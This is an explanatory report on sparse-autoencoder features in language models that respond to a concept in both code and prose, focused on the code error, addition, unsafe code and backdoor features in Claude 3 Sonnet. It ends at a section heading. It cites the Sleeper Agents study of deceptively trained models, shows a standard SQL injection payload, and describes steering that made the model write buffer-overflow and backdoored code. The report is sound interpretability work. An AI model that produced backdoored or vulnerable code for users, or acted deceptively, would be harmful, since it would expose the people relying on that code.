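# Features in language models that respond to a concept in both source code and prose

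## What a feature is, and what it means for one to respond to both code and prose

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. It uses the same weights for source code and prose. Researchers can break a model's internal activity into parts called features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or sadness.

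Some features seem to respond to a concept in both code and prose. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model, and reported features that respond to both concrete and abstract versions of the same idea. One example was a feature that responds to code containing a security vulnerability and to general discussion of vulnerabilities. Such a feature would suggest that the model represents vulnerabilities in a way that does not depend on whether they appear in code or are described in prose.

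A feature may also respond to both code and prose simply because they share words. Programmers write variable names, comments and error messages in English, so a feature that responds only to the word "password" will fire in both. Distinguishing such a feature from one that responds to a concept requires some knowledge of what a feature is and how researchers find out what it does.

### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

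Before a language model processes a text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token becomes a vector, a list of often a few thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the feed-forward part works on each token position separately. Each part computes a result from the current vectors and adds it to them. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. These scores determine the probability the model gives each token of coming next.

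A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input, while its weights stay the same across inputs. Attention carries information forward, so the residual stream at a token also holds information about the text before it. At a plus sign in a program, for example, it can hold the fact that the program is joining a user's input to a database command. It cannot hold information from later tokens, so a feature for a flaw can fire only once the flaw is visible in the text so far.

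Single neurons, meaning single numbers inside a feed-forward layer, mostly don't correspond to single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. HTTP requests are the formatted messages that browsers send to web servers, so this neuron responds to both prose and something close to code, but that is not evidence that the two share a concept. Bricken and colleagues favour superposition as the explanation. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept gets its own combination of neurons, that is, its own direction in the space of activations. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

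### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions, and few are active at once, then a method that looks for a sparse set of directions might recover them. This is dictionary learning, and the usual tool for it is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the first half of the SAE, the encoder, takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a strength for every feature:

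$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}$ belongs to one feature and measures how far $x$ points in a certain direction. The bias $b_{enc}$ shifts the result, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. If a feature's row gives 3.2 and its bias is −2, the feature is active with strength 1.2. If the row gives only 1.5 at the next token, the sum is −0.5 and the feature is off.

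The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from the active features:

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of such directions plus a constant. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

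The first term penalizes bad reconstructions. The second penalizes feature strength, which pushes the SAE to explain each vector with few features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The second term includes the length of $d_i$ because the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by making $f_i$ tiny and $d_i$ huge.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The features don't capture the remaining variance, which is up to 35%, so we can't learn about it by testing them.

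Other designs enforce sparsity differently. One common type, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations. SAEs are also available for open models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, along with transcoders, which are related networks that imitate a feed-forward layer and are discussed later with attribution graphs.

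*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a number that helps to represent an input, and a concept as a quality that an input has or lacks. It calls a feature interpretable when the feature's values follow the presence or absence of one concept. Nothing in the loss refers to meaning, so whether a given feature is interpretable has to be tested.

### How a feature gets its name

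An SAE's features are numbered but not named. To name one, researchers run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature was most active, and look for what they have in common. With millions of features, another language model has to find the common element. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recorded activations over 10 million tokens of web text, showed an explainer model 40 short passages for each feature with the active tokens marked, and asked it for a description. A scoring model then used the description to predict which of a new set of passages would activate the feature.

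The choice of passages strongly affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples tend to be clear but miss the rest of what the feature responds to. This is a hazard when comparing code and prose, because a feature whose twenty strongest examples are all code will get a label about code, even if it also fires, less strongly, on many paragraphs of English. The reverse can also happen, particularly when the text sample contains little code.

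Labels are also coarse. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 features that an expert labelled by hand and counts only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" alone covers 101 features, and the expert's notes link some of these to algebra or scientific writing. So a dictionary could well have one feature for insecure code and another for prose about insecurity, both labelled "security vulnerability". Someone reading the labels would wrongly conclude that the two features share a concept.

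A feature can also have a good label but fail to activate on much of the text that the label describes. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write new texts resembling those that activated a feature most strongly, then counted how many of the new texts activated it. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. These are a small minority, but the new texts closely imitated the old ones. Going from code to prose is a much larger change, so misses are presumably more common there.

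Better labelling helps somewhat. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an AI agent propose several competing descriptions of a feature and test them with prompts designed to tell them apart. The resulting labels were better than those a model wrote in a single attempt.

### Steering

All of this concerns what makes a feature fire. To learn what the feature does, researchers intervene. They set it to a chosen strength while the model runs and watch the output, which is called steering. Since the reconstruction is a weighted sum, changing one feature's strength simply moves the residual stream along that feature's direction. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a common form of the intervention, which in symbols is

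$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where $h$ is the model's vector, $d$ the feature's direction and $\alpha$ the strength. A positive $\alpha$ amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Setting an active feature to zero, called ablation, tests whether the model was relying on it. When Templeton and colleagues held their Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

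The text a feature fires on can differ from the text the model writes when that feature is turned up. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separates input features, which follow patterns in the text the model has received, from output features, which push the model towards particular words. One feature in the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary". Turned up high, it makes the model write "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". Another feature makes the model write fluent sentences about hair, though it does not fire on the word "hair". In random samples of features from two Gemma 2 models, features rarely scored high for both roles. Input features were mostly in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third, while features in the middle scored low on both.

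Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the middle of the model. This conflicts less with the findings of Arad and colleagues than it may seem to, because they scored features by their ties to specific words, and a feature with a more abstract effect could do badly on both scores and still matter. A steering failure is therefore weak evidence against a shared concept, since the feature may track the concept well but have little direct influence on the next word.

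### Four grades of sharing

Take a login page that checks a visitor's password against a database. The programmer has built the query, written in the database language SQL, by joining strings together:

```python
query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE password = '" + password + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` in place of a password turns the condition into one that is true for every user. This is SQL injection. The standard repair sends the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats it as part of the command:

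```python
query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE password = %s"
cursor.execute(query, (password,))
```

A sentence describing the flaw might be "The login page pastes the password a visitor types into the database command, so the visitor can add commands." A matched sentence without the flaw would be "The login page sends the password a visitor types to the database separately from the command, so the visitor cannot add commands."

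Now suppose a feature fires on the flawed code and on the first sentence. There are at least four things this could amount to.

The feature responds to the word "password", which is an identifier in the code and a noun in the sentence. It would fire equally on the repaired code, or on a comment reminding someone to change their password. It stops firing when the identifier is renamed to `p` and the sentence says "whatever a visitor types" instead.

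A **same-topic** feature responds to databases, logins, or computer security in general. It still fires after the renaming because many other clues to the topic remain. It also fires on the safe versions because they share that topic.

A feature responds to the **same concept** if it activates on the flawed code but not on the repaired code, and distinguishes the two sentences in the same way. It must also stay active when the wording changes but the flaw remains. In the rest of this report, "shared feature" means a feature that meets this grade, which is the lowest that supports saying a feature represents a concept independent of its form.

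Changing the feature's strength has the same kind of effect in code and prose. Increasing it on the repaired code might lead the model to add a warning about injection, and increasing it on the harmless sentence might lead the model to write about attackers. Ablating it on the flawed code and prose should make the model continue as if nothing were wrong.

Firing alone separates the first three grades:

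| Grade | Code and prose with the flaw | Matched code and prose without it | Flawed texts with "password" taken out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | fires | fires | quiet |
| Same topic | fires | fires | fires |
| Same concept | fires | quiet | fires |

The lower grades resemble the terms of a small formal language that Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) built in *Semantic Regexes* to describe features, having surveyed thousands of them. Its basic terms are an exact string ("color"), the variants of a word ("colors", "coloring") and a field of related words ("red", "blue"). Another term can restrict any of these to a context such as politics. Exact strings and word variants count as "same words" here, and fields are close to "same topic". The language has no term for a flaw in how the parts of a program fit together, though someone using it could presumably name such a flaw as a field.

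A feature that earns the "same concept" grade responds to an instance of the flaw in the code and to a description of the flaw in the sentence. The second, harmless sentence may not be a fair control, because it still mentions the idea of visitors adding commands, even though it denies that they can. A feature for the idea of injection could reasonably fire there. The safest course is to use two kinds of prose control, one that denies the flaw and one on the same topic that never raises it, and to treat a feature that fails only on the denial as a partial success.

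Requiring identical changes in the logits would be too strict a standard for the "same effect" grade. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed single features from Gemma 2 in many different contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Among 10,632 features that were selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in, and that had enough data to judge, only 25 shifted the logits in one consistent direction. Features that support copying a word from earlier in the prompt were no more consistent, because copying "apple" and copying "car" must raise the logits of different words. These tests used one layer of one small model and didn't compare code with prose. Still, if a feature's effect varies this much within prose, there is little reason to expect identical logit changes across code and prose, where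 the likely next tokens also differ. The effects have to match in meaning instead, and a person or another model has to judge whether they do, which leaves room for wishful interpretation.

The grades are not strictly cumulative, because a feature could meet the one for effect without meeting the one for concept. For example, an output feature in Arad and colleagues' sense might push the model towards talk of injection in both code and prose without firing selectively on injection in either.

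### Why firing on both kinds of text is weak evidence

The best evidence on how often surface cues are mistaken for concepts comes from a related question, whether features respond to reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took features that other researchers' methods would have labelled as "reasoning" features because they fired much more on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary web text. When they inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into ordinary text, between 45% and 90% of the candidates became measurably more active, across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then tested 248 of the features that withstood this, and none passed. In this second test, a language model wrote two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that made the feature fire, and rewordings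 of real reasoning that made it stop.

That test is harsh because the language model had up to ten rounds to find a handful of exceptions, so a feature that is right nearly all the time could still fail. "Reasoning" is also a vaguer concept than SQL injection, which code either has or lacks. But the same criteria apply here almost unchanged. A feature should fire on the concept, ignore words that merely tend to appear with it, and still fire when the text is paraphrased.

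Ma and colleagues also offer a reason why an SAE might capture the cue rather than a richer pattern. Suppose a vector contains two parts of length 1, a cue that always points in one direction and a richer pattern spread at random over 100 others. When the SAE's directions line up with these, the sparsity penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every strength and sets any smaller strength to zero. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the cue drops from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared size. The richer pattern has a typical strength of only 0.1 in each direction, below the cut of 0.2, and by their bound it keeps at most about 5%. If it were spread over 400 directions, it would keep less than 0.01%.

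A programmer can write an injection flaw in many ways, whereas "password" and "query" look much the same everywhere. The argument therefore seems to apply, provided the model has no single direction for the flaw. If the model does have one, the flaw is also a stable, one-dimensional signal, and the penalty is no greater for it than for the cue. The dispute is about whether such a direction exists, which can't be determined from the mathematics.

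How strongly a feature responds to code and to prose also matters. Templeton and colleagues found that the features they checked match their labels closely when strongly active and less closely when weakly active. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A feature that fires strongly on flawed code and weakly on prose about flaws may likewise be responding to the prose only as something related to its concept, and we would miss this if we recorded only that it fires on both.

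With millions of features to choose from, anyone who looks for one that fires on a few snippets of code and a few sentences will find some, and most will respond to topics, words or punctuation rather than the concept. When Templeton and colleagues searched for features, they often added "negative" prompts, which resemble the target texts but lack the concept, and discarded any feature that fired on those too. The strength of the evidence for a reported feature therefore depends largely on which negative texts the researchers tried, and on whether they tried them in both code and prose.

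## The code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues described a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on many kinds of programming mistake in several programming languages. They call it the code error feature and label it 1M/1013764, because it is feature 1,013,764 in their dictionary of about a million features. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024, and later models may represent errors differently.

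Templeton and colleagues conclude that this feature represents a broad variety of errors in code. They do not claim that it is shared between code and prose. Their evidence for features that cover both concrete and abstract versions of an idea comes from the unsafe code feature, which the next section covers along with a backdoor feature. The code error feature is still a good place to start because they tested it in several ways in code and once in prose.

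### The three dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues applied their three SAEs to the residual stream in the middle of the model, because they expected to find abstract features there. The residual stream is also smaller than the feed-forward layer, so training took less compute. They trained the SAEs on text similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's pretraining text, with no images and none of the chat-formatted conversations that Anthropic used later in the model's training.

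Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in the 1M dictionary were dead, 35% in the 4M dictionary and 65% in the 34M dictionary. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million features that fired at least once.

Dictionaries with more working features can have features for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, counting how often each name occurred in a sample of similar text. A dictionary had an even chance of containing a feature for a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. For the smallest dictionary, that is a little less than once in a million tokens. Programming errors in general are surely more common than that, but a particular mistake in an obscure language may not be. A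 missing feature doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, since the model could list all of London's boroughs but even the 34M dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

The code error feature comes from the smallest dictionary, where features tend to be broadest. In an example of feature splitting, a single San Francisco feature in that dictionary corresponds to two features in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M one. The code error feature may split in the same way. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many features represent different kinds of errors, but they don't trace this feature into the larger dictionaries.

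*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical reply posted online, raises the question of whether a feature in one dictionary has any counterpart in another. It finds related entries from the 34M dictionary for only 7 of 22 safety-related features that Templeton and colleagues listed from the 1M dictionary. A commenter objected that the published list was not meant to be complete, and offered to bet that searching the larger dictionary would turn up at least some of the missing features. The objection seems right, so the tally is weak evidence that features in the smaller dictionary lack counterparts in the larger one.

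### What makes the feature fire

The first test was a short Python session with a misspelled variable name:

```python
>>> def add(left, right):
...     return left + rihgt
...
>>> add(1, 2)
```

The name `rihgt` is undefined, so Python stops with an error when it runs the function. The feature fires almost continuously once the misspelled name appears. The prompt contains no error message, so the feature can't simply be responding to words like "Error" or "Traceback".

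Templeton and colleagues then tried the same function, with the same misspelling, in C and in Scheme, and the feature fired in both, though their syntax differs. C puts statements inside braces and declares the type of every variable. Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, wraps everything in parentheses and writes the plus sign before the numbers it adds.

All three programs contain the string `rihgt`, so the feature might have been a detector for typos, or even for this typo. *Scaling Monosemanticity* tests this by putting the same misspelling into English, in a request to simplify walking directions that include the instruction to turn "rihgt". The feature did not activate. This is a good control for the "same words" grade because the critical string is identical in the code and the prose.

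Two further tests used code without any typo. The feature fired on `1 / 0`, and on a function that prints a message `n` times when the session called it with `n` set to −1. Templeton and colleagues describe the second case as invalid input, but Python would raise no error, because a loop over `range(-1)` runs zero times and the function prints nothing. A feature that strictly predicted crashes should have stayed off. This one seems closer to "something is wrong with this code", or perhaps the model wrongly predicted a crash.

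In a larger sample of text, Templeton and colleagues found that the feature fires on array overflows, assertions that can't be true (such as `1==2`), strings added to integers, writes to a null pointer (a memory address that points nowhere), and programs that exit with a code signalling failure. These errors have few words or symbols in common, so within code the feature comes close to the "same concept" grade.

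It is less clear how often the feature fires on correct code. Templeton and colleagues measured how well activations matched a label for four simple features, including the Golden Gate Bridge one, but not for the code error feature. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates by eye from their graph that the bridge feature fits its name in fewer than 10% of the cases where it is active, and that these are the cases where it is most strongly active. It then asserts that the code error feature also fires on many things that are not errors, so an alarm based on it would go off too often. This claim extrapolates from a feature about a landmark to one about code. It could well be correct, since features tend to become less specific as their activations weaken, but nobody had measured this for the code error feature.

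### Steering the feature

Templeton and colleagues next steered the feature by clamping it, or holding it at a fixed strength at every token. If the feature's current strength is $f$ and the chosen strength is $c$, clamping adds $(c - f)$ times the feature's direction $d$ to the model's vector. Suppose the feature's highest strength in the training text was 10 and its strength on some token is 6. Clamping it to three times the maximum sets it to 30, which adds $24d$ to the vector.

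Setting the feature to three times its maximum activation caused the model to invent an error in a version of the program with no misspelling. Instead of the answer, 3, the model wrote a full Python error report with the false claim that `+` does not support two integers. The report included a made-up file path containing a real person's name, which Templeton and colleagues redacted.

They also gave the model the misspelled program with the feature clamped to minus five times its maximum. Normally the model predicts a Python error saying that the name `rihgt` is not defined. With the feature suppressed, it predicted what the program would have printed without the bug. When they also added an extra `>>>` to the end of the prompt, which marks the start of a new line of code, the model rewrote the function with `right` spelled correctly.

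These results show that the feature influences the model's output in a way that fits its label, but they leave some doubt about exactly what the influence is. A feature that only made error reports more or less likely would explain the first two results, since the model would give the ordinary answer once an error report became unlikely. The rewrite is harder to explain that way, though a model writing the function again would probably spell `right` correctly because almost all code does. Templeton and colleagues also warn that the rewriting depends on the details of the prompt.

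The suppression was also much stronger than an ablation. In the example above, switching the feature off would add $-6d$ to the vector, while clamping it to −50 adds $-56d$, more than nine times as much. The encoder never produces negative strengths, so clamping put the model in a state that the SAE never assigns to ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues usually had to go beyond a feature's normal range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because several related features normally fire together, and they were changing only one.

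A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggested that weak activations of other features might together represent a code error, then cited the suppression result as evidence against this. But suppression that strong along one direction could easily outweigh a contribution from other features. Ablating the feature while leaving everything else in place would better test whether the model depends on it.

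With the feature suppressed, the model behaved as though code is correct unless something marks it as wrong. A later study, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), reports a similar asymmetry. It found features that detect incorrect code but none that detect correct code well.

Templeton and colleagues also tested a simpler way to find a steering direction. For code errors, they subtracted the model's average activity on one or two error-free examples from its average activity on one or two examples with errors, then added the difference to the vector. They tried this method on seven concepts for which feature steering had worked. It worked as well as the features for two concepts but gave no useful steering for the other five, including code errors. With so few examples, the difference probably contains much that is unrelated to errors,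 and Templeton and colleagues accept that a larger set of examples might work as well as the SAE.

### The limits of the prose test

All the steering prompts for this feature were terminal sessions, and all the outputs were code, program output or error reports. The experiments therefore don't show whether raising the feature's activation would make the model write about bugs in an ordinary English paragraph. The only evidence about prose comes from the walking directions.

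The feature does not fire on the typo in the English directions, so Templeton and colleagues infer that it is not a general typo detector and is at least partly specific to code. The first inference holds, but the second goes slightly beyond what the test shows, because a typo in directions is not the English counterpart of a program error. A reader understands "turn rihgt" as "turn right", while Python stops at `rihgt` because no variable has that name. Even a feature that responds to program errors in any form would not be expected to fire on the directions.

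The table compares what three possible features would do on the tested prompt and on three others that would separate them:

| Prose prompt | Errors in code only | Program errors in code or prose | Anything that goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking directions with "rihgt" (tested: quiet) | quiet | quiet | probably fires |
| "The function crashes because a variable name is misspelled." | quiet | fires | fires |
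| "The function adds two numbers and returns the result." | quiet | quiet | quiet |
| "The cake collapsed because the baker forgot the eggs." | quiet | quiet | fires |

The test is evidence against the last column but can't distinguish between the first two. That would require running the second prompt, with the third as a control. If the feature fired only on the second prompt, that would be some evidence that it is a shared feature, but a few paraphrases without "crashes" or "misspelled" would be needed to rule out a response to those words.

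A different kind of prose test would use text that itself contains an error. The code examples include division by zero and a request to repeat something −1 times. Both are easy to put into English, for example as an instruction to share twelve apples equally among zero children. Such sentences would test whether the feature responds to impossible instructions in prose as well as in code, whereas a description of a bug would test whether it responds to discussion of errors. A feature could easily respond to one and not the other.

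Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outside researchers can't run these prompts and measure the feature's activation, but they can look at the examples that Templeton and colleagues published.

### The strongest examples

The paper shows eight snippets from the 20 texts that activated the feature most strongly. Templeton and colleagues drew such examples from Common Crawl, a large public scrape of the web, and the Pile, a research collection of text. According to *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), the Pile includes code from GitHub, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, posts from the technology forum Hacker News, and chat logs from channels about the Ubuntu operating system.

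Five of the eight examples are plainly code. They include a function named `thisFunctionCrashes` in what looks like Lua, a C++ template that calls `hahahaICrash()`, and a macro in a dialect of Lisp that divides 1 by 0. The other three come from people writing to each other. In a chat log, someone pastes a script one line at a time, including `exit 1`, which reports failure. In what looks like a forum post, a line of code writes to a null pointer, and the author then continues in English. The last example has a message of thanks that ends with the joke instruction `REPEAT UNTIL 0==1`, which would never finish, and then the title of a Hacker News post.

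The feature does not depend on the layout of a source file, since it can pick out a line of broken code in the middle of a conversation. But in each of the three conversational examples, the part that fits the label is the fragment of code, so these examples don't show that the feature responds to prose about bugs.

Several of the snippets contain English words about failure in names that programmers chose. Besides the two functions whose names refer to crashing, there is a module called `notAValidPythonModule` and a web address that begins with "wrong.host". Most of these programs were presumably written to fail, as demonstrations or tests. The feature may respond partly to English descriptions of failure, which would hint that it also responds to prose. It is equally possible that words like "crash" strengthen a code feature's response when the surrounding code is already broken. The words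 can't fully explain the feature's activity, because `1 / 0` and `rihgt` contain none of them. Renaming `hahahaICrash` to something neutral, and separately putting the word "crash" in a harmless sentence, would show how much the words contribute.

None of the eight examples is a plain English sentence about a bug, but little can be concluded from this. If two of the top 20 examples were such sentences, a random choice of eight would miss both about a third of the time. Templeton and colleagues also chose their eight to be representative, not at random. In addition, the strongest examples are a poor guide to weaker activity, as Paulo and colleagues found for feature labels generally.

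### Syntax features and the addition feature

The same paper describes simpler code features, which track elements of syntax and other low-level details. Shown together on a program, they look like the colouring that a code editor applies. These carried over to some extent from Python to related languages such as Java, but not to more distant ones such as Haskell. The difference in appearance is easy to see in a function that adds two numbers:

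```
Python    def add(left, right): return left + right
Java      int add(int left, int right) { return left + right; }
Haskell   add left right = left + right
Scheme    (define add (lambda (left right) (+ left right)))
```

The Haskell code here has no `return` and no brackets or commas around the inputs, so a feature for any of those would have nothing to respond to. Scheme looks at least as different from Python, yet the code error feature fired on it. This suggests that the feature depends less on how the code looks than the syntax features do. The comparison is rough, though. Templeton and colleagues picked the syntax features mainly because they fired on Python, which makes poor transfer to other languages more likely. The tests also used different languages, C and Scheme for the code error feature and Java and Haskell for the syntax features.

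Templeton and colleagues expect that more abstract features will tend to span more programming languages, but they report only one concrete example so far, the code error feature. This example shows that such a feature can exist, but not how common such features are. Generalizing between programming languages is also a smaller step than generalizing from code to prose, because a C program and a Scheme program can contain the same bug, while an English sentence can usually only describe it.

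Another feature in the 1M dictionary, number 697189, responds to functions that perform addition. Templeton and colleagues tested it with more closely matched pairs of programs. The feature fires on the name of a function called `bar` when `bar` returns `x + y` but not when it returns `x * y`, a difference of one character. They then made `bar` call another function instead of doing the arithmetic itself. The feature fired if the other function added and not if it multiplied, even though the multiplying version of the program still contained an addition function elsewhere. The feature therefore depends on what `bar` computes, which the model has to infer from the function it calls, and not just on the presence of a plus sign.

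To see whether the model uses the feature, Templeton and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to the output when the model had to run code containing an addition function. The feature was among the top ten. They also clamped it to five times its maximum while asking the model for the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and explained in English that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

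In this experiment, the addition feature, which was identified from code, changed the model's English description of code. No published test of the code error feature showed such an effect. But the prompt was still a program, and the model may have computed the wrong answer and then described it. Templeton and colleagues report no test of whether the addition feature fires when a character in a story adds up prices, or of what it does in programming languages other than Python.

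## The unsafe code and backdoor features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The usual example of a feature that responds to a concept in both code and prose is Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for security vulnerabilities, which Templeton and colleagues call the unsafe code feature. Its number is 1M/570621, so it comes from the same dictionary as the code error feature. They also describe a backdoor feature, 34M/1385669, from their largest dictionary. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses normal checks such as passwords.

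"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes the unsafe code feature as activating on security vulnerabilities and the backdoor feature as activating on discussions of backdoors. The unsafe code feature was found with code samples, while the backdoor feature is known mainly from text about backdoors. The two were also tested in different ways, so neither has a complete set of results in both code and prose.

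### How the unsafe code feature was found

Templeton and colleagues found most features by running one or a few prompts and looking at which features fired most strongly. This often turns up features for punctuation, syntax or particular words. For the unsafe code feature alone, they used a small dataset of secure and vulnerable code adapted from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues about language models trained to behave deceptively.

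They then fitted a linear classifier to the features' activity on this code. A linear classifier computes a score

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ on a piece of code, $w_i$ is a weight and $b$ is a constant. A score above zero means "vulnerable". Fitting adjusts the weights until the scores agree with the true labels as far as possible. A feature that fires mostly on vulnerable code tends to get a large positive weight, while one that fires equally on both kinds is of little use to the classifier. Templeton and colleagues used the classifier only as a way to search for features that tell the two kinds of code apart.

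The secure examples are a control for features that respond to programming or computer security in general. Templeton and colleagues don't say how closely they matched the two sets, but this is a better control than many reported features have.

A feature could match the vulnerable examples by luck, because the dictionary has 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) features. If the dataset had 20 examples and each feature independently had a 50% chance of firing on each one, the chance that a given feature fired on exactly the vulnerable examples would be one in $2^{20}$, so on average one feature in the dictionary would do so. This overstates the problem, because real features fire much less often and the dataset may have been larger. Still, a feature's success on the examples used to pick it is weak evidence of what it represents. The results with images and steering are stronger evidence because they come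 from outside that dataset.

### What is known about the backdoor feature

An appendix to the paper labels the backdoor feature "Discussion of backdoors in code". Claude wrote most of the labels there, and the researchers wrote some by hand. Labels like these can omit a feature's weaker responses, so this feature may also respond weakly to actual code.

Templeton and colleagues do not report whether the feature fires on a program that contains a backdoor but no words about backdoors. A test could compare the feature's activation on a login function that accepts one fixed password for every account, with neutral variable names and no comments, to its activation on the same function without the fixed password. The feature's label already covers prose about backdoors, so this is the most obvious missing test.

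The same appendix lists a feature for the word "vulnerability" in the context of security, 1M/598678, in the smallest dictionary, which also contains the unsafe code feature. The unsafe code feature could still respond to prose about vulnerabilities, because several features can fire on one token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", for example, the five most active features in the largest dictionary included one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A sentence about a vulnerability might likewise activate one feature for the word and another for the concept. Anyone checking the claim about prose has to make sure that they are looking at the feature for the concept.

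### Responses to images

Templeton and colleagues report that both features also respond to images. The unsafe code feature fires on people bypassing security measures. The backdoor feature fires on hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, jewellery with a concealed USB drive, and advertisements for keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types.

The researchers trained all three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on text alone. But Claude 3 Sonnet also accepts images, which it converts into vectors that pass through the same residual stream as text. An SAE's encoder can take any vector of the right length, so the researchers could apply it to images without retraining it. If the backdoor feature fires on an image of a hidden camera, the model's vectors for that image and for text about software backdoors must share a component along the feature's direction. The SAE can't have learned this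 link from images, because its training data contained none.

A photograph of a hidden camera contains no code or English, so shared words cannot explain a feature's response to it. The keylogger advertisements are weaker evidence against that explanation because the model may be able to read their text.

The image evidence has other gaps. Templeton and colleagues chose their images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, and they don't say how many unrelated pictures activated these two features. They found that some features fire on many images regardless of content. When they searched for features that respond to a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, they filtered these out by discarding any that also fired on a picture of Taylor Swift. A picture of an ordinary, visible camera would be a closer control for the backdoor feature, but they don't report one.

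The pictures also make it harder to say what the features represent. A person getting round a barrier is bypassing a security measure, while an insecure program only contains a flaw. A hidden camera is a backdoor only in a loose sense, so the backdoor feature may represent something broader than its label, like "a concealed means of access or spying", which would include software backdoors. That concept would still be abstract, and arguably more impressive.

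### Steering and generated code

Templeton and colleagues clamped the unsafe code feature to five times its highest observed strength and compared the model's output on a small C program with its normal output. The program copies the text "Hello, World!" into newly reserved memory and prints it. The text has 13 characters and C adds an end marker, so the copy needs 14 bytes. The model normally reserved 14 bytes and released them at the end, but with the feature clamped it reserved only 13 and never released them.

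Reserving too little space causes a buffer overflow, a well-known source of vulnerabilities in which a program writes past the end of its reserved memory. Failing to release memory is bad practice but is less often a security problem. The steered program also no longer prints a line break after the text, a third difference that Templeton and colleagues don't discuss and that has nothing to do with security.

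All three changes are omissions, so this one example is also consistent with a feature that makes the model write careless code, or just shorter code. A better test would use a task in which the unsafe version is no shorter than the safe one, such as the database query in the SQL injection example. Another useful test would suppress the feature on a prompt where the model usually writes vulnerable code, to see whether the code becomes safer. Templeton and colleagues don't report either test or the feature's effect on ordinary English.

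Turning up the backdoor feature made Claude write a program containing a backdoor, with helpful comments and variable names such as `socket_backdoor`. This is the most direct link between prose and code in the 2024 results, because researchers know the feature as one that fires on discussion of backdoors, and turning it up produced one in code. The addition feature worked in the opposite direction, since its label came from code and steering it changed an English explanation.

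The variable names, however, suggest a simpler explanation. The feature may only make the word "backdoor" more likely. Once the model has written `socket_backdoor`, its ordinary knowledge of programming would lead it to write code that fits the name. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by preventing the model from writing "backdoor" and its synonyms, then checking whether the program still contains a backdoor. Someone who wanted to hide a backdoor would also be unlikely to name it in the code, so the output looks more like a demonstration of the topic than an attempt to deceive anyone.

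### The claim about discussion and instances

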